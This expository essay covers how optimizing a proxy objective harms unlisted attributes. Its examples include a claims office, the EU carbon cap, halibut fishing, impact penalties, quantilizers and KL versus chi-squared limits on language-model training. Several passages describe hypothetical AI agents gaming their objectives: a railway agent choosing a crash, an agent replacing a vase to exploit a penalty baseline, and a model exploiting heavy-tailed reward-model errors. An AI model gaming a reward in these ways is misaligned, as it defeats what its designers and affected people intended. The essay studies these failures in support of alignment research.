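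In general, floors on the listed attributes guarantee a minimum level of an unlisted attribute if it is a *non-negative combination* of them, meaning a sum of the listed attributes, each multiplied by a number that is zero or greater. Here both multipliers are one-third, so floors of 8 and 7 guarantee a level of 8/3 + 7/3 = 5. The multipliers are also shadow prices, so raising the accuracy floor from 8 to 9 raises the guaranteed level of understanding by one-third.

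Farkas's lemma gives the converse. Suppose at least one plan meets all the floors. If no such non-negative numbers exist, some change of plan lowers the unlisted attribute without lowering any listed one. The optimizer can repeat that change until it runs out of hours or the unlisted attribute reaches its lowest possible level.

For example, people may also value being heard in person, which only interviews provide. Expressing that attribute as a combination of accuracy and courtesy requires a weight of −1/3 on accuracy and 2/3 on courtesy. Because the weight on accuracy is negative, protecting the attribute would require a ceiling on accuracy, and head office has only a floor. Replacing interviews with twice as many hours of letters keeps courtesy the same and raises accuracy by 3 per interview hour replaced. With 7 hours of letters and no interviews, the office meets both floors and nobody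 is heard in person. This takes two more hours than before, so a manager short of time wouldn't choose it, but the floors would allow it.

### What a new action does to the guarantee

Now suppose the office buys software that drafts letters in batches. The letters are correct and polite, so each batch adds 1 to accuracy and 1 to courtesy. Claimants find them confusing, so each batch takes 1 from understanding. With a₃ batches, the floors become

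a₁ + 2a₂ + a₃ ≥ 8 and 2a₁ + a₂ + a₃ ≥ 7,

and understanding is a₁ + a₂ − a₃. Eight batches, with no interviews or full letters, meet both floors and take understanding to −8, where zero is the level with no activity at all. Further batches would take it lower still. If a batch needs six minutes of staff time, the office meets its floors in 48 minutes instead of 5 hours, and the manager can use the difference to close about 17 more claims.

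Higher floors can't fix this, because that would require two non-negative numbers that add up to −1, the effect of a batch on understanding. Doubling both floors would make the problem worse, because the manager could meet them with 16 batches, which would take understanding to −16. Head office has to set a floor for understanding itself or limit the software. It could not have seen the problem in its records, since understanding would have been at 5 or above on every day before the software arrived.

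Real effects are seldom exactly proportional. When they aren't, the algebra describes only small changes from the current plan, and a guarantee that holds for small changes may fail for large ones.

### Counting the ways an optimizer can move

The number of floors needed to protect everything at once depends on how many independent actions the optimizer has. If the manager can change only the length of appointments, two floors are enough. One could protect accuracy, which falls when appointments get shorter, and the other could protect the number of people seen, which falls when appointments get longer. With two independent actions, the possible plans form a flat surface, and it takes at least three straight lines to enclose an area. With d independent actions, it takes at least d + 1 floors.

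The reason is that d floors or fewer always leave a way out. If d listed attributes respond independently to the d actions, the optimizer can solve d equations in d unknowns to find a change of plan that raises every listed attribute by one. If there are fewer than d, or some respond in the same way as others, it can find a change that leaves them all where they are. It can keep going in that direction, and something people value may be falling all the while. (Holding three attributes exactly fixed does stop a manager with three actions, but only because it bars a rise as well as a fall, so it counts as three floors and three ceilings.)

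This count depends on what the optimizer can do, not on how many things people value. If d + 1 well-placed floors enclose the possible plans, then every attribute that responds proportionally has a lowest level, even if nobody has thought of it.

That level may still be far too low. The claims office has four activities, and the lowest possible level of each, together with the 100-hour limit, makes five constraints. These bound the manager's plans on every side, but they still allow a plan in which the office closes 368 claims a day and checks none of them. Bounding the plans is useful only when the minimum levels are high enough to rule out outcomes people couldn't tolerate.

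Each new independent capability adds one to d. A list with the minimum number of floors is then one short, so the new action always lets the system get around the floors. A longer list may still be enough if the new action lowers an attribute on it. The small language model that Lamparth and colleagues trained has roughly three billion parameters and so, in principle, as many independent ways to change. Training probably uses far fewer, but nobody knows how many, and developers can't write a floor for each.

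### The right list with the wrong weights

Instead of putting floors under the omitted attributes, a designer could write all of them into the objective. That objective may still exchange one attribute for another at different rates than people would. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem using *tradeoff proxies*, objectives that rise with every attribute people value but may get these exchange rates wrong.

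Theorem 6.1 of Cross and colleagues concerns the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. Suppose every attribute has an upper and a lower limit. Then some tradeoff proxy brings people's value down to a given level or below, as the optimizer's power grows without limit, if and only if the frontier contains a state with value at or below that level. Cross and colleagues prove this by taking any point on the frontier and constructing an objective that rises with every attribute and has its only maximum at that point. The worst tradeoff proxy therefore leads to the worst state on the frontier.

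Their example is an AI agent that buys ingredients and prepares meals for a restaurant. Its objective rewards both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and it has accurate data on both. Cheaper ingredients allow more meals but make customers less satisfied. At one end of the frontier, the restaurant serves as many meals as it can and sacrifices satisfaction completely. This outcome can be optimal even for an objective that rewards satisfaction.

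Neth's two-attribute world, where 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20 and people value x + y, shows how wrong the weights have to be. It again starts at (3, 3), with a value of 6, but the proxy now includes both attributes and gives x too much weight.

| Weight on x, with y at 1 (illustration) | Final x | Final y | Value to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 3.32 | 3.32 | 6.64 |
| 2 | 3.74 | 2.74 | 6.47 |
| 4 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 6.00 |
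| 8 | 4.15 | 1.15 | 5.30 |
| 19 or more | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

At a weight of 19, listing y in the proxy has the same result as leaving it out. But a designer could overrate x by up to four times without leaving people worse off than at the start. This setup tolerates such errors because each further unit of x uses up twice as much as the last. The claims office doesn't, because an hour of deciding always closes four claims. There, giving 3 points for an hour of checking results in no checking, just as giving no points does.

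The theorem proves that harmful proxies exist, but not that training will produce one, as Cross and colleagues make clear. Estimating the chance that it will would require an assumption about which objectives training tends to produce. They considered assuming that training favours simple objectives, but the estimate could then be almost arbitrarily high or low, depending on the formal definition of simplicity.

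They also examine a different safeguard, in which researchers compare an agent's ratings of particular outcomes with people's. In one example, a railway agent controls two switches, which together have four possible settings. People rate the settings 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and, for the one that causes a crash, 0. The agent agrees about the first three but rates the crash 1.0, so it will choose the crash. With ten switches there would be 1,024 settings, and a single disagreement would involve less than 0.1% of them. In this finite model, unless people rate some outcome as perfect, only complete agreement rules out an agent that chooses the worst one.

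### Floors under everything

Setting a floor under every attribute at its starting level prevents loss, whatever the weights in the objective, because every state the floors allow is at least as good as the start in every respect.

The drawback is that the floors block any overall improvement that makes even one attribute worse. If the two-attribute world starts at (4, 2), it already uses all 20 units, so the floors keep it there with a value of 6, although people would prefer 3.32 of each. In the claims office, the manager could still bring in a better form but couldn't move an hour from breaks to checking, even if the staff agreed. Head office could allow such trades by setting the floors somewhat below the starting levels. People could then lose at most the difference in value between the starting state and a state with every attribute at its floor.

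### Changing the list as the world changes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose keeping the list short and revising it. Their Theorem 3 shows that a proxy made of the most sensitive attributes is safe for an efficient robot to optimize, but only near the starting point. In Proposition 4, people therefore check the state of the world at regular intervals, put the currently most sensitive attributes into the proxy, and let the robot run until the next check. This guarantees steady improvement if the robot moves too slowly to leave the safe neighbourhood between checks and doesn't interfere when people change its objective.

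The guarantee can end early. If the list has room for two attributes, it ends when the three most sensitive attributes are equally sensitive, because nothing then determines which two to list. In the recommendation system, where value is the sum of four attributes whose squares add up to at most 100, this happens at levels of 3, 3, 3 and 8.54. People then get a value of 17.54 out of a possible 20.

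Proposition 5 avoids this by also requiring the robot to leave every unlisted attribute unchanged. People then list the most and least sensitive attributes together, so the robot moves resources from where they matter least to where they matter most. In the illustration below, each pair stays on the list until the robot can gain no more from it.

| Attributes on the list (illustration) | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Value |
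|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 8 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 18 |
| Revenue and well-being | 5.83 | 4 | 4 | 5.83 | 19.66 |
| Revenue and engagement | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5.83 | 19.83 |
| Diversity and well-being | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |

Value never falls, so it must eventually level off. It can't level off while any two attributes differ in sensitivity, because listing those two would raise it again. Once all the sensitivities are equal and no resource is idle, the state is the best possible, provided that each attribute has diminishing returns and needs at least as much resource per unit as it grows. Listing two attributes at a time is therefore enough, however many there are.

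Neth's objection that someone would have to measure every attribute and its sensitivity applies fully here, because any attribute may have to go on the list at some stage. The robot must also hold the unlisted attributes constant, which is hard if nobody can measure them.

That last requirement is probably the hardest to meet in practice. British officials paid family doctors for performance on a kind of rotating list of indicators, but nothing protected performance on the retired indicators, and it typically fell well below trend. Without that protection, rotation can turn into the cycle that Kushnirsky saw in Soviet planning.

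### Contracts that leave things out

Economists and lawyers have long dealt with the same difficulty in *incomplete contracts*, agreements that don't specify what should happen in every case. Parties leave gaps by mistake, because working out and drafting every clause is expensive, or because no court could enforce some clauses. According to *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025), a complete contract would match an AI system's behaviour to its principal's aims in every possible state of the world. The paper considers this infeasible because real applications are too complex to cover case by case and nobody can fully translate human values into a reward.

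Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argued that gaps of this kind need not matter, at least in the models economists were using. Suppose a buyer and a seller will trade one of two goods next year and can't yet describe either. They expect one to be worth 20 to the buyer and cost 12 to make, and the other to be worth 15 and cost 5. Their contract can refer to "the good with the larger gain", which is the second, and they can identify the physical object once both goods exist. Either party might lie about which good that is, so the contract also sets rules for making and challenging proposals, under which honesty is each party's best choice.

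For a wide class of models, this gives both parties the same payoffs as a contract that described everything. The parties must be able to forecast the probabilities of their payoffs and commit not to renegotiate, though in the usual models the result holds without that commitment if both are at least slightly averse to risk. Maskin and Tirole acknowledge that the difficulty of describing the future matters in reality, and were criticising the theory for not explaining why. *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) responds with a model meant to give incomplete contracts a rigorous basis.

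Their argument suggests that in the claims office example, head office could stop listing attributes and instead pay the manager according to how well off everyone ends up. But the theorem assumes that both parties know afterwards how much each of them values each outcome. Often nobody can value the omitted attributes, even afterwards. For example, a claimant who gives up after a curt phone call and never appeals doesn't appear in any record.

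Another reason ordinary contracts work despite their gaps is that law and custom fill many of them. A contract to paint a house doesn't mention the neighbour's flowerbeds, but a painter who tramples them to save time is still liable, and most painters wouldn't do it anyway. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite earlier work in which Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield suggested that law and economics could help with AI objectives for this reason. An AI system that understood such implied terms could protect attributes that nobody had listed, but only if it treated those terms as part of its instructions. An optimizer that knows the customs but is scored only on its proxy objective can use that knowledge to find breaches nobody will notice.

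## Capping total resource use to protect attributes nobody listed

Head office can limit how many hours the manager may move, wherever they come from, instead of relying on customs or a longer list. This is an *aggregate cap*, a limit on total resource use or total change that doesn't specify particular attributes.

### How much a cap guarantees

If the claims office normally spends 50 hours a day deciding claims and head office caps this at 60, the other activities together can lose at most 10 hours a day. To enforce the cap, head office needs to count only the hours spent deciding claims.

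Let dᵢ be the hours taken from unlisted attribute i, and let the cap require d₁ + … + dₙ ≤ B. The sensitivity of an attribute, the value lost per hour taken, may change as the drain grows. Let S be the highest sensitivity that any unlisted attribute reaches on the way from the starting state to the final one. Now imagine the hours leaving a few minutes at a time, always in the same proportions. Each hour's worth of minutes costs people at most S, and at most B hours leave in total, so

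loss ≤ S × B.

If no hour is worth more than 3 points to people, capping the total hours taken at 10 limits the loss to 30 points. This holds however many attributes there are, including those nobody has thought of. The limit is a worst case, because the last hour taken usually hurts more than the earlier ones. If taking d hours from an attribute causes d²/2 points of harm, the harm per additional hour is d. Taking 4 hours then gives a bound of 4 × 4 = 16 points, but the actual harm is 8.

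The bound assumes that every valued attribute draws on the metered resource. Careful reading of claims breaks this assumption because it takes up deciding time. A manager who tells staff to skim can close more claims without shifting any staff hours, so a cap on deciding hours would not stop this. A cap on claims closed would stop it, but would also block the better form, which lets staff close five claims an hour with no harm to anyone.

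The bound is also useless if taking a small amount of resources from some attribute would be ruinous. Suppose backing up the claims records takes ten minutes a day, and people would lose 500 points if the backups stopped. That is 3,000 points an hour, so a 10-hour cap guarantees only that the loss stays below 30,000. Backups need their own floor, which lowers S to the highest sensitivity among the attributes that remain exposed.

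Finally, the meter has to count hours taken without subtracting hours given back. If a new rule raises checking from 20 hours to 25 while deciding rises from 50 to 60, conversation and rest lose 15 hours in total, although deciding gains only 10.

### Floors under a binding cap

In the earlier example with four identical attributes, each of the first three floors made the harm worse. Suppose head office now caps the total drain at 4 hours.

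| Floors (illustration) | Total harm without a cap | Drain on each exposed attribute with a cap of 4 | Total harm with a cap of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 9.4 | 1.33 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 12.5 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 0 | none | 0 |

With three floors or fewer, the manager wants more than 4 hours, so the cap binds. When a floor restores an hour to one attribute, the manager takes an hour from another, because the cap now has room for it. The leakage rate is one, as it is under a fixed quota.

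The cap still reduces harm in every row where there is any. It also lowers the manager's score before effort from 48 to 32. If each point of the score is worth 0.2 to people, they net 4.4 with the cap and no floors, compared with at most 1.6 without a cap.

The harm is 2 only if the manager spreads the drain evenly. A manager who found one attribute much easier to cut would take all 4 hours from it, and the harm would be 8 even with no floors. The cap limits harm to 8 in this example, and each added floor moves the harm closer to that limit unless the floors cover every attribute.

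A floor helps if the attribute it protects matters much more than the others. With the cap in place, protecting one of the four attributes reduces total harm if people mind its loss more than 2⅓ times as much as the same loss from any other. Without the cap, about 1.7 times is enough, because some of the drain disappears instead of moving to the other attributes.

### Europe's carbon cap and the waterbed effect

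The European Union's emissions trading system has a cap of this kind. Power stations, factories and other large emitters must hold allowances for what they emit, and the EU limits how many it issues. According to Carbon Brief's *What the EU’s carbon market review means for climate action*, one allowance covers a tonne of carbon dioxide or its equivalent. Companies buy about 57% of allowances at auction. They get the rest free, which is meant to discourage them from moving to countries with looser rules.

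When a country closes a coal plant under a fixed emissions cap, the plant's owner no longer needs its allowances, so other firms buy and use them. The closure lowers the price of allowances but leaves total emissions over the life of the system unchanged. Economists call this the *waterbed effect*, because pushing down on a waterbed in one place doesn't change how much water it holds. Bruninx and Ovaere (2022), in *COVID-19, Green Deal and recovery plan permanently change emissions and prices*, say the system worked this way during the 2009 recession, which may have helped to keep prices low for almost a decade.

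The coal closure acts like a floor under a binding cap, with a leakage rate of one, so other emitters undo the whole cut. This displacement does no extra harm to the climate. The country has paid for a cut that doesn't lower total emissions, though its own people may breathe cleaner air.

In 2018 the EU added a rule that let some of these cuts last. When more than 833 million allowances are in circulation, allowances equal to a share of that total go into a reserve instead of being auctioned. From 2023, regulators cancel allowances in the reserve above a certain level. Perino (2018) describes the change as temporary in *New EU ETS Phase 4 rules temporarily puncture waterbed*. Once circulation falls below 833 million, the reserve stops taking in allowances, and cuts in one place again free up allowances for emissions elsewhere.

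For illustration, suppose a closure frees 10 million allowances while circulation is far above the threshold, and the reserve takes in 24% of the surplus a year. It absorbs 2.4 million of the freed allowances in the first year, 1.8 million in the second and 1.4 million in the third. If it then stops, and regulators cancel those 5.6 million, other firms can use the remaining 4.4 million. The leakage rate is 0.44. (Bruninx and Ovaere report the opposite fraction, the share of a cut that lasts, and confusingly call it "waterbed leakage".)

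The rule can also make a climate policy backfire. If a government announces that a coal plant will close after the reserve has stopped taking in allowances, firms expect plentiful allowances later, so the price falls now. Firms then cut their emissions less today, so fewer allowances are left over and regulators cancel fewer. In simulations of rules that the Commission had proposed at the time, Bruninx and Ovaere found that a tonne of cuts announced in this way could raise total emissions by as much as 2.36 tonnes. Perino, Willner and colleagues also list reversing the effects of other climate policies among the reserve's faults, along with volatile prices and vulnerability to speculation.

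The EU is weakening the cancellation rule. The Commission proposed ending it in April 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU tightens carbon market rules but keeps controversial invalidation tool* reports that regulators had cancelled more than 3 billion allowances by October, when negotiators for Parliament and the member states agreed to keep the rule but raise the threshold for cancellation from 400 million to 700 million. Parliament approved the deal on 24 November by 403 votes to 78, according to Adnkronos' *Ets, l’Europarlamento cambia le regole del mercato della CO₂*, but the Council must still formally adopt it. The reserve could then keep up to 300 million more allowances and release them when they become scarce. This would partly restore the waterbed effect, where emissions cut in one place reappear elsewhere.

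### Fishing days, boats and hooks

The carbon cap limits emissions directly, but fishery managers have often capped something easier to count, such as fishing days. Suppose 100 boats each fish 100 days a year with 1,000 hooks and catch 2 tonnes a day, for a total of 20,000 tonnes. Managers then halve the season to 50 days. If each owner fits 2,000 hooks and catches 4 tonnes a day, the fleet still takes 20,000 tonnes, but the owners have spent more on gear and the crews have worked harder.

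In the halibut fishery off Alaska, biologists set an allowable catch, and managers closed the season when they expected the fleet to reach it. The managers did not limit boats or gear, so owners who wanted a bigger share added both. The fleet caught its allowance faster, and managers kept shortening the season. By the early 1990s, a season that had lasted for months had shrunk in the main fishing areas to two or three openings of about 24 hours each.

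Crews fished through storms and without sleep, and they abandoned lines they had no time to haul in. Buyers received most of the year's halibut within days and had to freeze it. The limit on total catch did much to protect the fish, but the limit on fishing days reduced safety, rest and freshness. In 1995 regulators gave each owner a share of the allowable catch instead. Owners could catch that share in good weather, and the season lengthened to about eight months.

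A cap on fishing days fails because fishers can replace days with more boats, hooks and labour, and so use more of whatever those substitutes require. The European carbon cap has a similar but smaller gap because it limits tonnes of carbon dioxide but not the use of wood. In July 2026 the Commission proposed letting plant operators offset their emissions by burning biomass and storing the carbon dioxide underground. Graichen, Gores and colleagues (2026), in *Out of balance*, warn that this could put more pressure on the biomass supply or divert biomass from materials to fuel.

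### Limiting how much a robot changes

AI researchers have proposed caps for systems that could affect many things nobody has listed. The simplest in principle is Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's impact-minimizing robot, which keeps every omitted attribute at its starting value. This amounts to a cap with B set to zero, but nobody can name or measure everything the robot would have to keep unchanged.

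Researchers have therefore tried to measure change in the world as a whole. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell cite a 2017 proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein to penalise an AI for the difference between how the world is likely to turn out with it and how it would have turned out if the AI had never existed. It is hard to decide which differences should count. Every action moves some air molecules, and a measure that treats all changes alike would give moving them as much weight as breaking a vase.

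*Relative reachability*, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, counts lost options. It asks which states the agent could still bring about, compared with those it could have brought about by doing nothing. Suppose a room has ten possible arrangements, and a robot could reach all ten if it stayed still. If it breaks a vase on the way to its goal, it can reach only five, because the other five include an intact vase. The penalty is the average loss, 0.5, multiplied by a weight. Walking around the vase leaves all ten within reach and costs nothing. (The full version also discounts states that take longer to reach.)

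The baseline has to be chosen carefully. In one of Krakovna's examples, a robot earns a reward for taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls and breaks. If the penalty compares the world with one where the robot did nothing from the start, the vase is broken in the baseline, so the robot has an incentive to collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Comparing each action with doing nothing from that moment on removes this incentive.

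*Attainable utility preservation*, by Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, bases its penalty on goals instead of states. The method gives the agent some extra goals, which can be arbitrary, and penalises any action that changes how well it could pursue them. Suppose the agent could score 10 on each of three such goals after doing nothing, and 8, 13 and 10 after a certain action. The changes are 2, 3 and 0, so the penalty is their average, 1.67, times a weight. The rise counts as well as the fall because the method also aims to stop the agent gaining power it doesn't need.

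Both measures penalize total change, so a large enough reward outweighs the penalty. They also measure harm by what the agent can still do afterwards. A manager who cancels all checking for a month loses few options, because checking can start again at any time, but claimants whom the office wrongly refused that month may never reapply.

The original experiments date from 2018 to 2020 and mostly used small grid worlds with a handful of objects. They are good evidence that a penalty can protect a vase nobody mentioned, but much weaker evidence about systems that write software or run an office, where almost every useful action changes many things.

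### Choosing from the best of the ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* (2016) limits how strongly plans are selected for the proxy objective, instead of how much they change. It starts with a base distribution, a way of choosing plans that is already considered fairly safe, such as copying what a competent manager does. It ranks those plans by the proxy objective and picks one at random from the top fraction q, keeping the plans' relative frequencies from the base distribution.

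Suppose the claims office has 1,000 past daily rotas and picks at random from the 100 that closed the most claims, so that q is 10%. Each of those 100 had one chance in 1,000 under random copying and now has one in 100. No rota has become more than ten times as likely. Whatever harm people care about, therefore, its average can be at most ten times what it was before:

expected harm under the quantilizer ≤ expected harm under the base distribution ÷ q.

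This works for any kind of harm that is never negative, even if nobody has specified it. If ordinary rotas do an average of 3 points of harm a day, the quantilizer does at most 30 on average. If 2 of the 1,000 rotas would be ruinous, the chance of picking one is at most 2%. A maximizer would choose the top rota every time, even if it were ruinous.

Taylor also showed that a quantilizer gets the highest expected score of any method that gives this guarantee for every possible harm. So if designers know only that ordinary behaviour does little harm on average to the attributes they left out, they can't get a higher expected score with the same guarantee.

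The same reasoning applies to a result by Cross and colleagues about a world that can vary continuously. In their setup, researchers test an AI's values at random points and accept them if they rarely differ much from people's. However strict the test, some values that pass it are catastrophic. The proof takes people's own values and adds a thin spike at the worst possible state, so that the AI rates that state as the best. A narrow enough spike will pass any such test, but an unlimited optimizer will still find it.

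A quantilizer would mostly avoid the rare states where the AI's values are far from people's. Suppose values run from 0 to 1, and the AI's differ from people's by more than 0.05 on only 0.1% of the states in the test distribution. A quantilizer that uses this distribution as its base, with q at 5%, picks one of those states at most 2% of the time. The value to people is then at most 0.07 below what the AI expects, with 0.05 from ordinary errors and 0.02 from the rare large ones. Cross and colleagues don't calculate such a bound, but they conclude that designers should consider quantilizers.

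The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. If managers already neglect something, the quantilizer may neglect it up to 1/q times as much. The guarantee also weakens over a chain of decisions. An agent that picks from the better half of its options ten times can make a particular sequence up to 2¹⁰ (1,024) times as likely as it was under the base distribution. A designer can avoid this by applying the limit to whole plans, but then needs a base distribution over whole plans. The method also cannot find a plan much better than anything in its base distribution, and finding such plans is often the reason for using a powerful optimizer.

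### Limits on divergence and the problem of heavy tails

Developers of language models already use a looser limit of this type, a penalty for moving a model away from its starting point. They usually measure this movement by the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of how many times more likely the new model is to give each answer than the starting model. Like an hours cap, the penalty isn't tied to any particular attribute. It also makes displacement likely, as in the earlier example where a length penalty pushed all the movement into confidence.

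Because the KL divergence is an average, it can stay small even when a very rare output becomes far more common. Suppose a reward model's errors have a *heavy tail*, meaning that huge errors are rare but not vanishingly so, and the chance of an error above t points is 1/t³. About one answer in a trillion then scores at least 10,000 points too high. A model that gives such answers 1% of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by about 100 points or more without getting any better.

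| Measure of change (illustration) | Size of this change | Would a typical tight limit stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.22 | No, if the limit is 0.25 |
| Chi-squared divergence | about 100 million | Yes |
| Largest increase in any answer's probability | 10 billion times | Yes, since a quantilizer with q at 10% allows 10 times |

If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one point, a KL divergence of 0.22 could raise the average error by at most 0.66 points. Thomas Kwa and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this contrast. When errors are heavy-tailed, a KL penalty can allow enormous scores for answers that are no better for people than the original model's. When errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, optimization improves the answers. The reward models they examined seemed to have light tails, so heavy tails are probably a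 risk to test for rather than a problem in every training run.

In *Correlated Proxies* (2025), Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan study the other measure, the *chi-squared divergence*, which averages the squares of the relative changes in probability. They consider a proxy that correlates with what people want as long as the system behaves normally. Such correlations can vanish under optimization pressure, which Neth explains by Theorem 1. *Correlated Proxies* shows that limiting the chi-squared divergence preserves part of the correlation's value.

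Suppose the proxy's correlation with people's values is 0.8 and gains are measured in standard deviations. The part of the proxy unrelated to those values then has a weight of √(1 − 0.8²), or 0.6. At a chi-squared divergence of 0.25, the system can raise that part by at most √0.25, or 0.5, which adds 0.3 to the proxy. A proxy gain of 0.45 must therefore include at least 0.15 from something people want, and dividing by 0.8 gives a true gain of at least about 0.19. At a divergence of 1, the unrelated part could add as much as 0.6, so a proxy gain of 0.5 would not guarantee any true gain.

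They also measure change by the situations a system ends up in, not only by the actions it takes. A driver who turns the wheel slightly has barely changed their actions, but the car may end up in a ditch. In their experiments, which included simulated traffic control and insulin dosing, limiting the chi-squared divergence over situations generally worked better than the usual KL limit over actions. This is the most practical recent addition to older work on quantilizers, though it needs a reference policy that is already decent and a proxy known to correlate with people's values.

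### A cap or a list

| | Floors under listed attributes | Cap on total drain | Quantilizer or divergence limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| What someone must measure | Every attribute on the list | Total use of the shared resource | How likely ordinary behaviour is to produce each plan |
| What someone must judge | Which attributes to list and how high to set each floor | How sensitive the most critical exposed attribute could be | Whether ordinary behaviour is safe enough |
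| Benefit lost | Improvements that need a listed attribute to fall | Improvements that need more of the resource than the cap allows | Plans far better than ordinary ones |
| Typical failure | The drain moves to something unlisted | The optimizer substitutes an input nobody meters, or drains one critical attribute | Harm already present in ordinary behaviour multiplies |

The cap's advantage is largest when there are many omitted attributes of similar, moderate importance. An office that leaves an attribute off its list may lose that attribute altogether, while an office that sets a cap but underestimates S by a factor of three still has a limit on its losses, three times higher than it thought. But someone has to guess how much people would mind losing things that nobody has named, and there is no reliable way to do this. Experience with similar offices helps, as does starting with a small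 B and raising it while watching for complaints.

If people know which few attributes are critical, head office can set floors for those and cap total resource use to protect the rest. The floors still shift some of the drain onto the exposed attributes, but the cap limits how much, and losing those attributes would do less harm.

A cap also replaces many separate arguments with one about a single number, and everyone it constrains has a reason to push for a higher one. Under current rules, the European carbon cap would fall almost to zero around 2039. The Commission's proposal of July 2026 would delay that to about 2048 and add 250 million allowances on top of the cap to pay for removing carbon from the air. Graichen and colleagues think the money will probably not pay for an equal amount of removal. Counting other extra allowances and the surplus from earlier years, they estimate that emissions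 in 2040 could be twice the cap.
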